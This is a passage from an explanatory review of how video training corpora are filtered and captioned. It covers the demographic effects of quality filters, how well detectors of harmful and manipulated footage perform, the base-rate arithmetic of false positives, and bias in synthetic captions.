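The best measurements come from still images. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined DataComp, a public benchmark for building collections of captioned images. Its standard filter keeps the image-caption pairs that are most similar according to CLIP, an OpenAI model that computes embeddings for both images and text. The researchers applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs, kept the top 30%, and compared that subset with the full set.

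To study gender, the researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 of the images and used about 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, which raised men's share of the faces from about 59% to 62%. The pass rate for images labelled male was only 3.8 percentage points higher. Among people under 20, however, the filter kept images of girls and women at a higher rate than images of boys and men. In older groups, it kept images of men at a higher rate.

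The filter also kept 48% of pairs with English captions, a higher share than for any other language, and it unusually often dropped captions that mentioned gay, lesbian or transgender people. Images that the researchers' method associated with Asian people had the lowest pass rate, followed by those for white, Latino and Black people, an order that doesn't simply follow the size of each group.

Stock photography websites had the highest pass rate of any category, by 20 points. Stock photographs usually show models acting out a scene, so a filter that favours them changes the behaviour shown in the data as well as the people. A high score also doesn't mean that an image is harmless. The filter passed 1,038 of the 4,104 pairs from websites that a commercial service had classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. That is 25%, not much below the overall rate of 30%.

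Hong and colleagues acknowledge that software guessed people's gender and race, often unreliably, and that the filter may have responded to something other than gender or race, such as better captions on the websites where one group's images appear. That would change the explanation, but the filtered collection would still contain fewer images of the other groups. These effect sizes can't be applied to video, because CLIP filtering measures how well a caption fits a picture, not motion or beauty.

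Aesthetic scores are closer to what video developers use. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which selected training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They compared about 1.2 billion images with the 625,000 that scored at least 6.5, a common cutoff. Captions that mentioned women were more likely than chance to appear in the top set, and captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. This filter therefore increased the share of women, whereas CLIP filtering had reduced it, as far as captions and faces can be compared. Because filters can have opposite effects, developers need to count who remains in the data to know the combined effect.

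The researchers also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, and none of the 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania did. Realistic landscapes and portraits scored highest. The predictor's training data helps to explain this. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, and AI enthusiasts rated most of the others, usually with one person rating each image. Earlier research on the contest ratings found that photographs in contests on themes such as fear tended to score lower. An aesthetic filter trained on such ratings may therefore remove frightening scenes simply because people like them less. Motif's developers use a different predictor, which would need its own audit.

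The suspicion that these scorers favour particular skin tones has weaker support. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, took 210 photographs of real faces, lightened or darkened only the skin in small steps, and scored every version. The LAION predictor gave lower scores to changes in either direction. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores about as much, so the scorer seems to penalise alterations to a photograph rather than a particular skin tone. The same predictor had appeared to prefer darker skin on generated faces, which suggests that audits using only synthetic pictures can mislead. The experiment tested only skin tone, so it can't show how the scorer treats hair, facial features, clothing or setting.

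Even an exact count of the people in a corpus wouldn't predict what a generator depicts. Cai and colleagues measured gender in WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned web videos, and found a slight lean towards women (−0.11 on a scale where positive values mean more men). Two generators associated with that data leaned strongly towards men, at +0.48 and +0.76. The generators also leaned towards white and Southeast Asian people, as the footage did, but more strongly. A generator's text encoder and its other training images may explain why the gender lean reversed.

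### Whether the filters improve the model

Developers filter out poor clips because they expect them to spoil the output. Some defects have an obvious effect, such as captions burned into the picture, which a generator trained on those clips will learn to draw. *Visko Orbis 1.0* adds that faults grow in long videos because each new stretch builds on the last. A small colour error becomes a lasting tint, and if a model has learned weak motion, its video may stop moving altogether.

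*VidaForge* comes closest to a controlled test on video. It cut 200,000 videos into 716,000 clips and filtered them for exposure, motion, visual appeal, visible text and duplication, accepting 352,000 and rejecting the rest. The study then trained a generator and a V-JEPA 2 model from scratch on four selections of clips, with three runs of each. Every run processed about 580,000 clips, counting repeats, so runs on the smaller selections went through their clips twice. The study scored the generator on VBench, a standard test of video quality and fit to the prompt, and tested whether the V-JEPA 2 model's features were good enough to recognise actions.

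| Training clips | Distinct clips | Generator's VBench score | Action recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and rejected together | 580,000 | 60.64 | 16.3% |
| Accepted only | 290,000 | 59.74 | 15.7% |
| Random half of the mixture | 290,000 | 59.48 | 15.3% |
| Rejected only | 290,000 | 59.42 | 15.1% |

Training on accepted clips worked slightly better than training on the same number of random ones, which supports the developers' reasoning. But training on the full mixture worked better than training on the accepted clips in all three runs of both models, so the rejected footage was still useful for training. For the generator, the gap between accepted and rejected clips was 0.32 points, less than the typical variation between runs.

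The experiment covers only the start of training, when the generator couldn't yet reliably produce coherent video. Its filters were also mild, keeping about half of the clips, while NVIDIA's pipeline keeps 4%. Careful selection may matter more later, when a model has learned the basics and is copying finer details. Motif's developers report a VBench score of 83.76% after training on fewer than 10 million clips, about the same as a model seven times larger trained on far more data, but they also changed the model's design.

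Neither of the VidaForge tests measures whom a generator depicts or how the people in its videos treat each other. The effect of quality filters on either remains untested, and none of these developers has published pass rates for different groups of people or kinds of behaviour. As a first step that requires no model training, other researchers could work out which scenes a given cutoff removes, because the VidaForge team has released 3.14 million clips with their filter scores and labels for subjects and actions.

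## How harmful and manipulative footage is detected

Safety filters screen for illegal, cruel or deceptive content, whereas the quality filters described so far assess how a clip looks and moves. Developers have four main ways to find such content. They can match files against a list of known illegal ones, run a classifier on a few frames, run another on the transcript, or use a video-language model to check the whole video against a written policy. Most of the evidence below concerns tools built to moderate video on platforms. Developers rarely publish how accurate their own training-data filters are.

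### Known files, single frames and transcripts

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of images and videos that investigators have confirmed as abuse, and a developer can compare these with the hashes of its own files without anyone viewing them. An exact hash finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look alike, so the developer has to decide how close two codes must be to count as a match.

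Amazon told US senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that it had scanned public web data before training on it. It said it found 1,098,047 instances of possible child sexual abuse material in 2025, which it removed and reported. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the tool compared files with a database of known material. The total is the number of flagged instances, not confirmed cases of abuse. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it sets an "over-inclusive threshold", which yields "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC, the US centre that receives such reports, found no actionable information in Amazon's reports.

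Hash matching detects only material that somebody has already found and confirmed, and most cruel or deceptive footage isn't on any list.

A frame classifier can recognise new material, but it analyses only one picture at a time. In *SAFEWATCH*, Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with Llama Guard 3 Vision, a Meta safety model for still images. They ran it on evenly spaced frames from each video and flagged the video if any frame was flagged. Its accuracy was 66.8% on sexual content but only 12.0% on violence. A single frame can show nudity, but the surrounding frames are needed to tell whether a raised arm is part of a punch or a wave.

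Flagging a video whenever any one frame looks harmful produces more false alarms as more frames are checked. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames would wrongly flag $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$ of harmless videos if it checked 20 frames of each and its errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Requiring most frames to look harmful would reduce false alarms but miss brief harmful footage.

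Transcript classifiers can catch spoken threats, slurs and false claims, but transcripts are often short. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,379 harmful videos for *HARMVIDEOBENCH*, averaging 92 seconds, and the median transcript was 46 tokens, or a few sentences. A transcript also omits what the speaker is pointing at and whether the person being insulted is laughing or crying.

### Judging a video against a written policy

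SafeWatch, Chen and colleagues' model, takes a video and a set of written policies as input, so a developer can change what it looks for by editing the policies, without training a new classifier. Software first divides the video into events and picks one frame from each. The model then compares the frames with each policy separately, ignoring the parts of the picture that matter least to that policy. It writes a description of the video, a yes or no for each policy, and an explanation.

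The standard policies cover sexual content, harassment and bullying, violence, misinformation, illegal activities, and hateful or extreme content. The researchers tested SafeWatch on 830 real videos and 590 generated ones. On the real videos, SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and took 3.9 seconds per video. It did best on sexual content (89.6%) and worst on illegal activities (64.8%).

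These scores depend heavily on the prompt. When the researchers shuffled and rephrased the policies, SafeWatch's average accuracy fell to 64.7%, and when they exempted one subcategory from each policy, it fell to 64.5%. When they asked only for labels, with no description or explanation, GPT-4o rose to 82.2% and SafeWatch to 91.4%, so much of GPT-4o's apparent weakness came from the required answer format.

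In *SAFELENS*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) checked some of SafeWatch's two million training videos and found clear labelling errors, including a video of unverified medical claims marked as safe. They estimated whether each publicly available training video improved or worsened predictions on a separate set, kept 48,337, and trained a much smaller model on those. SafeLens runs a fast check first and reasons at length only when the result is uncertain.

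Nahin and colleagues also scored the models more strictly by making "safe" a category of its own. The SafeWatch paper's figures for each kind of harm included harmless videos, so correctly calling those safe raised the score. With this change, SafeWatch's average on generated videos was 59.5%, compared with 72.0% in its own paper. The first three columns of scores in the table come from the same 535 generated videos, and the last comes from 1,004 real ones.

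| Category | GPT-5.4 | SafeWatch | SafeLens | SafeLens, real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 94.0% | 88.0% | 92.3% | 88.2% |
| Harassment and bullying | 28.3% | 30.4% | 62.3% | 89.2% |
| Violence | 84.1% | 71.1% | 65.7% | 93.8% |
| Misinformation | 16.4% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 70.2% |
| Illegal activities | 52.6% | 23.1% | 70.5% | 93.0% |
| Hateful or extreme content | 47.6% | 62.9% | 89.8% | 61.3% |
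| Safe | 90.8% | 90.8% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Average | 59.1% | 59.5% | 76.7% | 83.7% |

SafeLens has an advantage because the test videos come from the same collection as its training data. Even so, it labeled 9.5% of the safe real videos and 20.5% of the safe generated ones as harmful. GPT-5.4 made fewer such mistakes but missed most of the bullying and misinformation.

### Understanding why a video is harmful

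A detector can classify a video correctly for a poor reason, such as reacting to an ugly word in a caption. Wu, Kang and colleagues therefore wrote 4,137 multiple-choice questions, three for each of their videos. The videos cover violence, identity-based hate, misinformation, sexual exploitation, dangerous acts and bullying. The first question concerns what anyone can see or hear, such as a hateful slogan on screen. The second concerns what the clip conveys, perhaps through mocking narration. The third requires outside knowledge, such as knowing that a gesture is hateful only in one community.

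The best off-the-shelf model at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.0% on the first kind of question, 84.6% on the second and 65.8% on the third. People scored 98.9%, 97.5% and 96.2%. All 19 models showed the same decline, and the third kind of question was even harder for Chinese-language videos. A detector may describe a gesture accurately but fail to recognize it as an insult. With extra training and a store of background notes, a small model reached 70.1% on the third kind.

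This test can't measure how often the models raise false alarms, because every video in it is harmful. The human scores also overstate how well people judge such videos. They come from four trained annotators who already knew the policy, and the researchers had thrown out questions on which reviewers couldn't agree. Reviewers kept 77% of the questions an AI model proposed, and 12.6% of the proposals went to a senior annotator because reviewers disagreed about their level or evidence.

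Disagreement appears in the other projects too. For SafeWatch, several AI models debated each label and people then checked samples from 3,247 batches of videos. The checkers rejected 13.8% of the batches the first time. For SafeLens, two graduate students labelled 100 training videos, and their agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, which is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of videos on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 0.89 is high, but the students saw only videos that had survived the team's filter for bad labels. That filter probably removed many borderline cases as well, and a web corpus contains plenty of those.

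### Manipulation

A punch is visible in the footage. Manipulation is harder to find because it depends on how the footage relates to events outside it, or on what its maker wants from the audience. It takes several forms:

- An editor cuts the provocation from footage of a protest, so that the response looks like unprovoked violence.
- A narrator describes real pictures of a flood as today's when they are ten years old.
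- An actor plays a passer-by who happens to love a product.
- A propaganda film uses accurate pictures and loaded language to make a group look dangerous.
- Software puts a politician's face on someone else's body in a real interview.

In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models detect misleading editing and synthetic insertions. The team made 222 manipulated videos, with professional editors doing the cutting and splicing, and kept only those that fooled two leading models working from the video alone. Nine models then searched the web for related footage and tried to explain what was false. Each video contained three to five false points. The best model, GPT-5.5, found 61% of the points and fully explained 43% of the videos. Three researchers with editing experience, who could also search the web, fully explained 37% of a smaller set.

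Detection rates varied widely with the type of manipulation. GPT-5.5 found 82% to 99% of the false points when an editor had combined several sources, and 55% to 74% when the editor had rearranged or cut a single one. It found only 11% to 17% for swapped faces, generated segments and altered objects. The models often noticed that a generated segment didn't belong but mistook it for real footage from elsewhere. Because the researchers chose videos that had already fooled models, these figures understate how well detectors would do on cruder fakes.

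Ordinary editing can also look suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 16.7% of 60 authentic videos and two Claude models flagged 5.0% each, most often videos of daily life and product reviews. Two forensic detectors that look for visual traces of generation did much worse. They found almost nothing when the researchers averaged the results across frames, and they flagged 55% and 78% of the authentic videos when the researchers used the most suspicious frame.

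Searching the web for every clip would also be expensive. The researchers got the best results with up to six rounds of searching per clip, or up to 600 million searches for 100 million clips. A corpus filter will usually have to judge from the footage alone, which may not contain enough information to decide. *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (2026), a paper on misinformation in short videos, prompts models to answer 1 or 0 and avoid "undetermined", but a curator would do better to allow "undetermined" as an answer.

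Chen and colleagues acknowledge that guardrail models can't directly verify facts and rely instead on cues in the video. They tested their model, SafeWatch, on two collections containing both fake and genuine videos. On the first, it found 93.5% of the fakes, and 82.8% of the videos it flagged were fake. These percentages and its overall accuracy fit a test of 99 videos, 77 of them fake, so 78% of its flags would have been correct even if it had flagged every video. Those counts would also mean that it wrongly flagged 15 of the 22 genuine videos. On the second collection, it found 67.9% of the fakes and, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged 9 of 40 genuine videos.

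The cues can mislead. In one published example, SafeWatch flagged a man talking to the camera, followed by pictures and text about UFO sightings. A documentary about why people believe in UFOs could look much the same. Acting causes a similar problem. SafeWatch's collection counts about 3,000 acted videos as misinformation, but drama and comedy are acted too, and a staged scene is deceptive only when the audience doesn't know it is staged.

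The available measurements of propaganda detection come from text and still images. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) includes a text classifier for 23 persuasion techniques, such as oversimplifying an issue or attacking someone's reputation. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 41.8 out of 100 over all examples in nine languages. The score was 23.7 when every technique counted equally, however rare. *UkrMeme* (2026) notes that annotators often disagree about such labels, and that detectors do much worse on memes than on plain text.

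Video adds music, pacing and faces to the words, so there is little reason to expect propaganda footage to be easier to detect than written propaganda. The scores for "hateful or extreme content" don't measure propaganda detection, because the harmful videos in that category of SafeWatch's collection show self-harm, gore, antisocial behaviour and depression.

### What clipping removes

On average, SafeWatch's test videos last 61 seconds and contain about seven events, or roughly eight seconds per event. A training clip of a few seconds would often contain only one of those events.

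In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a surveillance camera films an alley for 65 seconds. People walk past for the first 14 seconds. For the next 22, a man walks slowly past a parked bicycle and several motorbikes and looks around. He then pulls at the bicycle, and finally lifts its back wheel and drags it away. The models that labeled the footage had access to their notes on earlier events, and they labeled the first two events harmless and the last two theft.

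If a curator cut this footage into four clips, the first two would pass a safety filter. The last would show a man dragging a locked bicycle, which could be his own if he had lost the key. A filter could reasonably keep or remove that clip, but either way the training data would no longer show that looking around was preparation for a theft.

Similarly, in the protest example, an editor removes the provocation to deceive, but software that cuts at every change of shot can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

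A developer could reduce this loss by checking each video before cutting it and attaching the result to every clip as a label. A second detector or a human reviewer could then use the label when judging the clips. Deleting every clip from a flagged video would remove too much, since one fight would exclude an entire film. Longer clips, such as those Visko's developers allow, would also help.

Loss of context affects news, education and satire most because they have to show what they criticise. A news report about a beating contains the beating, a lesson about fraud may act out a fraudulent phone call, and a comedian mocking a bigot repeats the bigot's words. The newsreader's introduction is usually a separate shot, so splitting the report at its cuts puts the violence in one clip and the explanation in another.

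The tests of these detectors give little evidence of how they handle such footage. None of the three has a separate category for news, education or satire, though Wu, Kang and colleagues suggest adding documentaries on hate speech to theirs. Chen and colleagues did collect harmless but borderline videos, such as young women dancing, mostly from platforms with stricter moderation. They trusted those platforms' moderators to have removed anything harmful, so the labels reflect the platforms' standards.

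Context can correct some of these errors. In one of Nahin and colleagues' examples, SafeLens's reasoning stage classified a video of a woman dancing as sexual content, then reclassified it as safe after receiving captions that mentioned a piano and a rehearsal room. A tighter crop or a shorter clip might have left out the piano.

These mistakes could affect a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge. News and documentaries often show people condemning an act, grieving over it or helping the victim. If a safety filter mistakes this footage for harmful content and removes it, the corpus loses those reactions. No experiment has measured this effect in video.

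### Rare harm in a large corpus

Even an accurate filter removes mostly harmless footage when harm is rare. Suppose a corpus has 100 million clips and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, are harmful. A detector with 95% recall finds 95,000 and leaves 5,000 behind. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also removes 1,998,000 of the 99.9 million harmless clips. The harmful share of what it removes is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 4.5\%$$

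where $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false-positive rate and $\pi$ is the share of clips that are harmful. If only one clip in 10,000 were harmful, the figure would be under 0.5%. To make even half of the removed clips harmful at the original rate, the detector would need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain so much harm. In the SafeLens test on generated videos, 73% were harmful.

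Losing two million clips may still be worthwhile. The filter cuts the rate of harmful clips from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000 and removes 2% of the corpus, whereas NVIDIA's pipeline discarded about 96% of its clips. But the lost clips will tend to be the news reports, dances and night-time street scenes that resemble harmful footage, so a loss of 2% overall could remove a large part of one kind of footage.

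Most detectors give each clip a score, and the developer removes clips that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful footage but also removes more harmless footage. The right balance depends on the kind of harm. Amazon's over-inclusive threshold makes sense for child abuse material, since keeping one real abuse image is far worse than losing many harmless files, but the same threshold for violence could remove much of the news footage.

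Another solution is to run a fast detector on every clip and a slower one on the clips it flags, then remove only those that both classify as harmful. In the table below, the 9.5% false-positive rate comes from a test of SafeLens on real videos. The other rates are illustrative, and the last row assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent.

| Screening method | Harmful clips left | Harmless clips removed | Harmful share of removals |
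|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 2% false positives | 5,000 | 1,998,000 | 4.5% |
| 95% recall, 9.5% false positives | 5,000 | 9,490,500 | 1.0% |
| Higher threshold: 80% recall, 0.2% false positives | 20,000 | 199,800 | 29% |
| Two detectors, each with 95% recall and 2% false positives | 9,750 | 39,960 | 69% |

The second detector keeps nearly two million harmless clips from being removed, but almost doubles the number of harmful clips left. In practice it would keep fewer harmless clips, because different models often flag the same ones by mistake. It also checks only the clips that the first detector flags, so it can't catch harmful clips that the first one misses. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), which describes a system of this type for moderating online video, lists harmful content missed at the first stage as a limitation.

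SafeLens instead divides the work between a fast stage and a reasoning stage. The fast stage takes about 0.04 seconds, and its answer, harmful or safe, is final if its confidence is at least 0.9. On the researchers' validation videos, it settled 67% of cases this way and was right in 95% of them. The rest go to the reasoning stage, which takes about five seconds. The average on the generated videos was 1.76 seconds, so one of the Nvidia B200 chips used in the test would take about five and a half years to check 100 million clips. A thousand chips would take about two days, or about four months for the 6 billion clips that Nvidia started with.

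Slower reasoning doesn't always reduce false alarms. On the generated videos, the reasoning stage alone recognised 78% of the misinformation, compared with 52% for the fast stage, but it passed only 78% of the safe videos, compared with 88%. Developers who want to add a slow stage to reduce false alarms should first test whether it does.

People can do the second check instead. At ten seconds each, the 2.1 million clips flagged in the first example would take about 5,800 hours to watch, or three years of work for one person. A team could finish in a few months, but the work would involve watching tens of thousands of disturbing clips. Wu, Kang and colleagues let their annotators pause, skip material or withdraw. Reviewing the flagged clips won't find the 5,000 harmful ones that the detector missed. Those are spread among 98 million others, so someone watching at random would see about 20,000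 clips for each harmful one they found.

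## How captions tell a model what it is watching

Video generators learn from clips paired with descriptions, as do video-language models when they learn to describe footage. A clip that passes every filter can still teach the wrong thing if its description is wrong. Uploaders rarely write useful descriptions. A title like "You won't believe what he did next" leaves out who is in the shot and what they do, and a clip from the middle of a long video has no text of its own. *GPIC* (2026), which presents a collection of 100 million still images, does not use the text that came with them for similar reasons, because it is often missing, noisy or only loosely related to the image.

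Developers therefore usually have another AI model write a new description, called a synthetic caption, for each clip. *LTX-Video* (2025) re-captioned its entire training set, and Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes captions written by multiple Gemini models at several levels of detail. Better captions can help a generator follow prompts. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) trained a captioner with the help of human critiques and used its captions to tune the open video generator Wan2.2. On 200 samples, the tuned generator followed prompts significantly better than a version tuned on captions from the same captioner before that training.

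### Three ways to write captions

The Chinese company Meituan uses several models to caption its training videos, according to its *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025). The main one describes what appears and what happens. Many captioning models describe still pictures well but struggle with actions and the order of events, so the developers tuned theirs on extra videos with detailed notes on the action. A classifier identifies camera movements, and another model identifies the shot size, lens and visual style. Software then translates captions between Chinese and English, shortens some and adds a random selection of the camera and style details, so each clip gets several descriptions.

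Meituan also uses the captions to balance its corpus. Software groups clips whose captions have similar embeddings, a language model names each group ("personal interactions", for example), and the developers add or reweight footage when a group looks too small or too large. If the captioner describes quarrels as conversations, the developers will undercount quarrels and overcount conversations.

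Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, train a captioner by testing whether its captions are useful. A language model that can't see the video answers multiple-choice questions about it from the caption alone, and the captioner's main reward is the share of correct answers:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[M(c, q_k) = a_k\big]$$

Here $c$ is the caption, $M$ is the language model, and $q_k$ and $a_k$ are a question and its correct answer. Smaller rewards encourage valid timestamps and discourage very long captions.

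The researchers then re-captioned a collection of 178,000 videos and continued pretraining a video-language model on it. The model averaged 45.9% on eight tests, compared with 39.6% when it trained on GPT-4o's captions of the same videos. The new captions' timestamps helped on three tests of finding when an event happens, where scores rose by an average of 13 points. Scores on the other five tests rose by an average of 2 points.

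The questions determine what the captioner learns to mention. The questions in CapRL++ cover when things happen and what is visible, such as what a woman is holding in her left hand. The researchers keep a question only if a vision model answers it correctly with the video and incorrectly without it. This removes questions that a model could guess, but also any that the vision model can't answer. If that model can't tell a nervous laugh from a happy one, a question about the laugh is removed, and the captioner gets no reward for describing the laugh correctly.

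*Motif-Video 2B* describes a method that needs less computation. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL takes evenly spaced frames from a clip and, in a single pass, produces both captions and tags for things like subject, action, picture quality and unsafe content. Its instructions forbid claims that the frames don't support and subjective comments on quality or atmosphere. Each clip gets a long caption of 150 to 250 words, a short one of 15 to 25 words, and a third consisting of the long caption's first sentence. Training uses the long caption 50% of the time, the short one 30% and the single sentence 20%. The instructions put camera work before action, so the single sentence may leave out the main event.

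The unsafe-content tag removes a clip from the corpus. Because the same pass produces the tag and the caption, one mistake can affect both. If the model mistakes an assault for horseplay, the clip stays in the corpus and trains the generator to associate horseplay with footage of an assault. A separate captioner might have described the blow and exposed the faulty tag. Motif's other filters mostly score looks and movement, so they are unlikely to catch the error. A slap that falls between two sampled frames would also be missing from both the tags and the caption.

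### One clip, four captions

In a hypothetical eight-second silent clip, a man in a grey coat steps in front of a younger man with a backpack outside a shop and puts a hand on his chest. The younger man steps back and raises his palms while a woman walks past. The clip doesn't show what led to this. A captioner could describe the scene in at least four ways.

| Type of caption | Caption | What a generator learns | What a video-language model learns |
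|---|---|---|---|
| Physical detail only | "A man in a grey coat puts a hand on a younger man's chest. The younger man steps back and raises his palms." | What this gesture and response look like | To report the contact without explaining it |
| With intent | "A man in a grey coat tries to intimidate a younger man." | That intimidation looks like a hand on the chest | To infer a threat from a hand on the chest |
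| With blame | "A man in a grey coat stops a troublemaker outside a shop." | That a troublemaker looks like a young man with a backpack | To assume that the person being stopped is at fault |
| With demographic terms | "A white man in a grey coat stops a young Black man outside a shop." | To link each group with its role in the scene | To mention race when describing a confrontation |

One pairing of clip and caption changes a model very little, but a captioner applies the same habits to millions of clips. A generator trained on captions like the one that assigns blame learns whom to show when a user types "troublemaker", while a video-language model learns whom to call a troublemaker when it describes a clip.

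A captioner can create this association even if the footage is balanced. Suppose young men with backpacks are half of the people being stopped in such clips, and the captioner calls 40% of them troublemakers but only 10% of the others. Their share of the "troublemakers" in the training data is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 80\%$$

An audit that only counted the people in the footage would find nothing wrong.

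Leaving demographic terms out of captions doesn't solve the problem, because the faces are still in the footage and the generator associates them with the remaining words, such as "stops" or "shop". Including the terms at least teaches the generator to follow a user who specifies them. But if captions mention race only when the person is Black, the generator will learn to associate "a man" with men who aren't Black.

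The best evidence that wording matters comes from still images. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) trained copies of an early version of Stable Diffusion on the same million images in the same order, changing only the captions. They then generated 100 images for each of 150 occupation prompts. They report that how often key terms, including gendered ones, appear in the captions strongly influences the trained model's bias. Captions could therefore help explain why Cai and colleagues found that generators leaned towards men even though the footage leaned slightly towards women.

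When Google tested Veo 3, it found that the model spuriously linked some terms to particular demographic groups and favoured lighter skin when the prompt didn't specify race. Google doesn't give a cause, which could be the captions, the footage or the text encoder.

Motif's ban on unsupported claims should rule out "troublemaker" and perhaps "tries to intimidate". But it can't make the captioner neutral, because even a purely physical description requires choosing between "puts a hand on" and "shoves".

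### Missing and invented details

A caption can also mislead by omission. If the captioner describes the same clip as "two men talk outside a shop", without mentioning the hand on the chest, a generator learns that conversations sometimes include such contact, and a video-language model learns not to report it. If the captioner instead invents a knife, the video-language model learns to report weapons that aren't there. Such inventions may reflect the captioner's expectations about who carries knives. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) warns that generated captions inherit the captioner's biases and can amplify them in the next model.

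Some caption errors change who did what. *VIVECaption* (2026) found that an off-the-shelf captioner often misidentified characters. In a clip of a confrontation, that mistake could turn the victim into the aggressor. Cropping can also make a caption wrong. *i1* (2026), a report on an image generator, notes that when the captioner sees the whole picture but the generator trains on a cropped one, the caption may describe things that were cropped out. Captioning the cropped images gave better results. In video, a crop could remove the man from a clip captioned "a man pushes a woman", leaving only a woman who stumbles for no visible reason.

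Developers often have to choose between captions that omit details and captions that get more of them wrong. On one test of describing actions, CapRL++ raised recall (the share of a clip's details that the caption mentions) from 23.9% to 40.6%, while precision (the share of the caption's statements that are correct) fell from 81.5% to 70.5%. The drop may overstate the errors, because the human reference captions leave out some details that CapRL++ described correctly.

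That trade may not suit a video generator. Yang and colleagues showed that their captions help video-language models, which is a different test. *Moving Alphabet* (2026) trained generators on captions with 35 different combinations of precision and recall. Precision mattered more than recall for whether the generator produced the attributes that users asked for. Low recall mainly increased the compute needed for training. With recall at 0.3, models needed two to four times as much compute to reach the same loss as models trained on correct captions. When precision was also 0.3, they never reached that loss.

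Developers sometimes remove captions from training data. Google removed unsafe captions and personal information from Veo 3's annotations, and separately filtered the videos for safety. It doesn't say whether it kept the clips whose captions it removed. If it did, the effect would depend on what text remained. Suppose a clip has two captions, "a man punches another man outside a bar" and "two men outside a bar", and the filter removes only the first. The generator then learns to associate a punch with a harmless prompt.

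A clip without a caption can still train a video generator. Motif's developers withhold the caption from 10% of examples anyway, a common technique that also teaches the model what footage looks like without a prompt. A generator trained on uncaptioned punches could learn to draw them without linking them to any word, so blocking the word "punch" in prompts would do little to keep punches out of its videos. Without those captions, a video-language model would have fewer examples from which to learn to recognise a punch.

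### Recognising manners in two cultures

A captioner that misreads a social situation may describe politeness as rudeness. A guest who twice refuses a gift before accepting it may be being polite, but a clip that ends after the second refusal could get the caption "she rejects the gift". *VideoNorms* measures how well models understand such situations, using 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed a norm for each situation, decided whether the characters kept or broke it, and cited evidence from their words and body language. Three annotators who had grown up in the culture shown in the clip then corrected Gemini's answers.

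They changed 18% to 26% of the entries for each American show and 42% to 53% for each Chinese one. Some of these changes may reflect disagreement between people rather than mistakes by Gemini. All three annotators agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones.

The researchers then tested seven open video-language models on 542 items that most annotators agreed on. When the characters had kept a norm, the odds that a model recognised this were 57% higher for American clips than for Chinese ones. For example, a model that was right 80% of the time on American clips would be right about 72% of the time on Chinese ones. The researchers found no such gap for broken norms, though they had fewer examples of those.

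Models also explained body language poorly. On a five-point scale, where 3 meant noticing the relevant cues without interpreting them, the best average score for non-verbal evidence was 2.41 on American clips and 2.63 on Chinese ones. The best scores for verbal evidence were 3.08 and 3.26, respectively. Without the transcript, one model's F1 score on American clips fell from 71.5 to 55.6. This is a concern for pipelines like Motif's that show the captioner only frames.

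Newer captioners may do better, and scripted television exaggerates some behaviour for drama or comedy. But the largest of three versions of one model did no better at the basic task than the middle one, so size alone may not fix the problem. Before captioning the whole corpus, a developer could have people from several cultures check sample captions of greetings, refusals and arguments.

### Labelling harmful clips instead of removing them

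Developers can also keep harmful footage instead of deleting it, and label it as unwanted in the caption. The model then learns what such footage looks like and how it differs from the rest. During generation, developers always give the model the label for acceptable footage.

The precedent comes from text, where Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a classifier to score every sentence in a training corpus for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. They put a "good" marker before sentences that scored below a toxicity threshold and a different marker before the rest. They trained a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to predict the text together with its markers, then started each generation with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of the output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

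Deleting toxic documents also worked well. But when the researchers used deletion to reduce badly formatted code and leaks of personal information, it moved the model further from a highly capable reference model than any other method. Models trained with labels mostly matched ordinary models on tests of ability, but not at writing working code.

Adding labels early also helped. A model trained with labels throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 on leaks of personal information (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for one that got them only in the second half. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to teach a model good behaviour from the start than to have it learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it.

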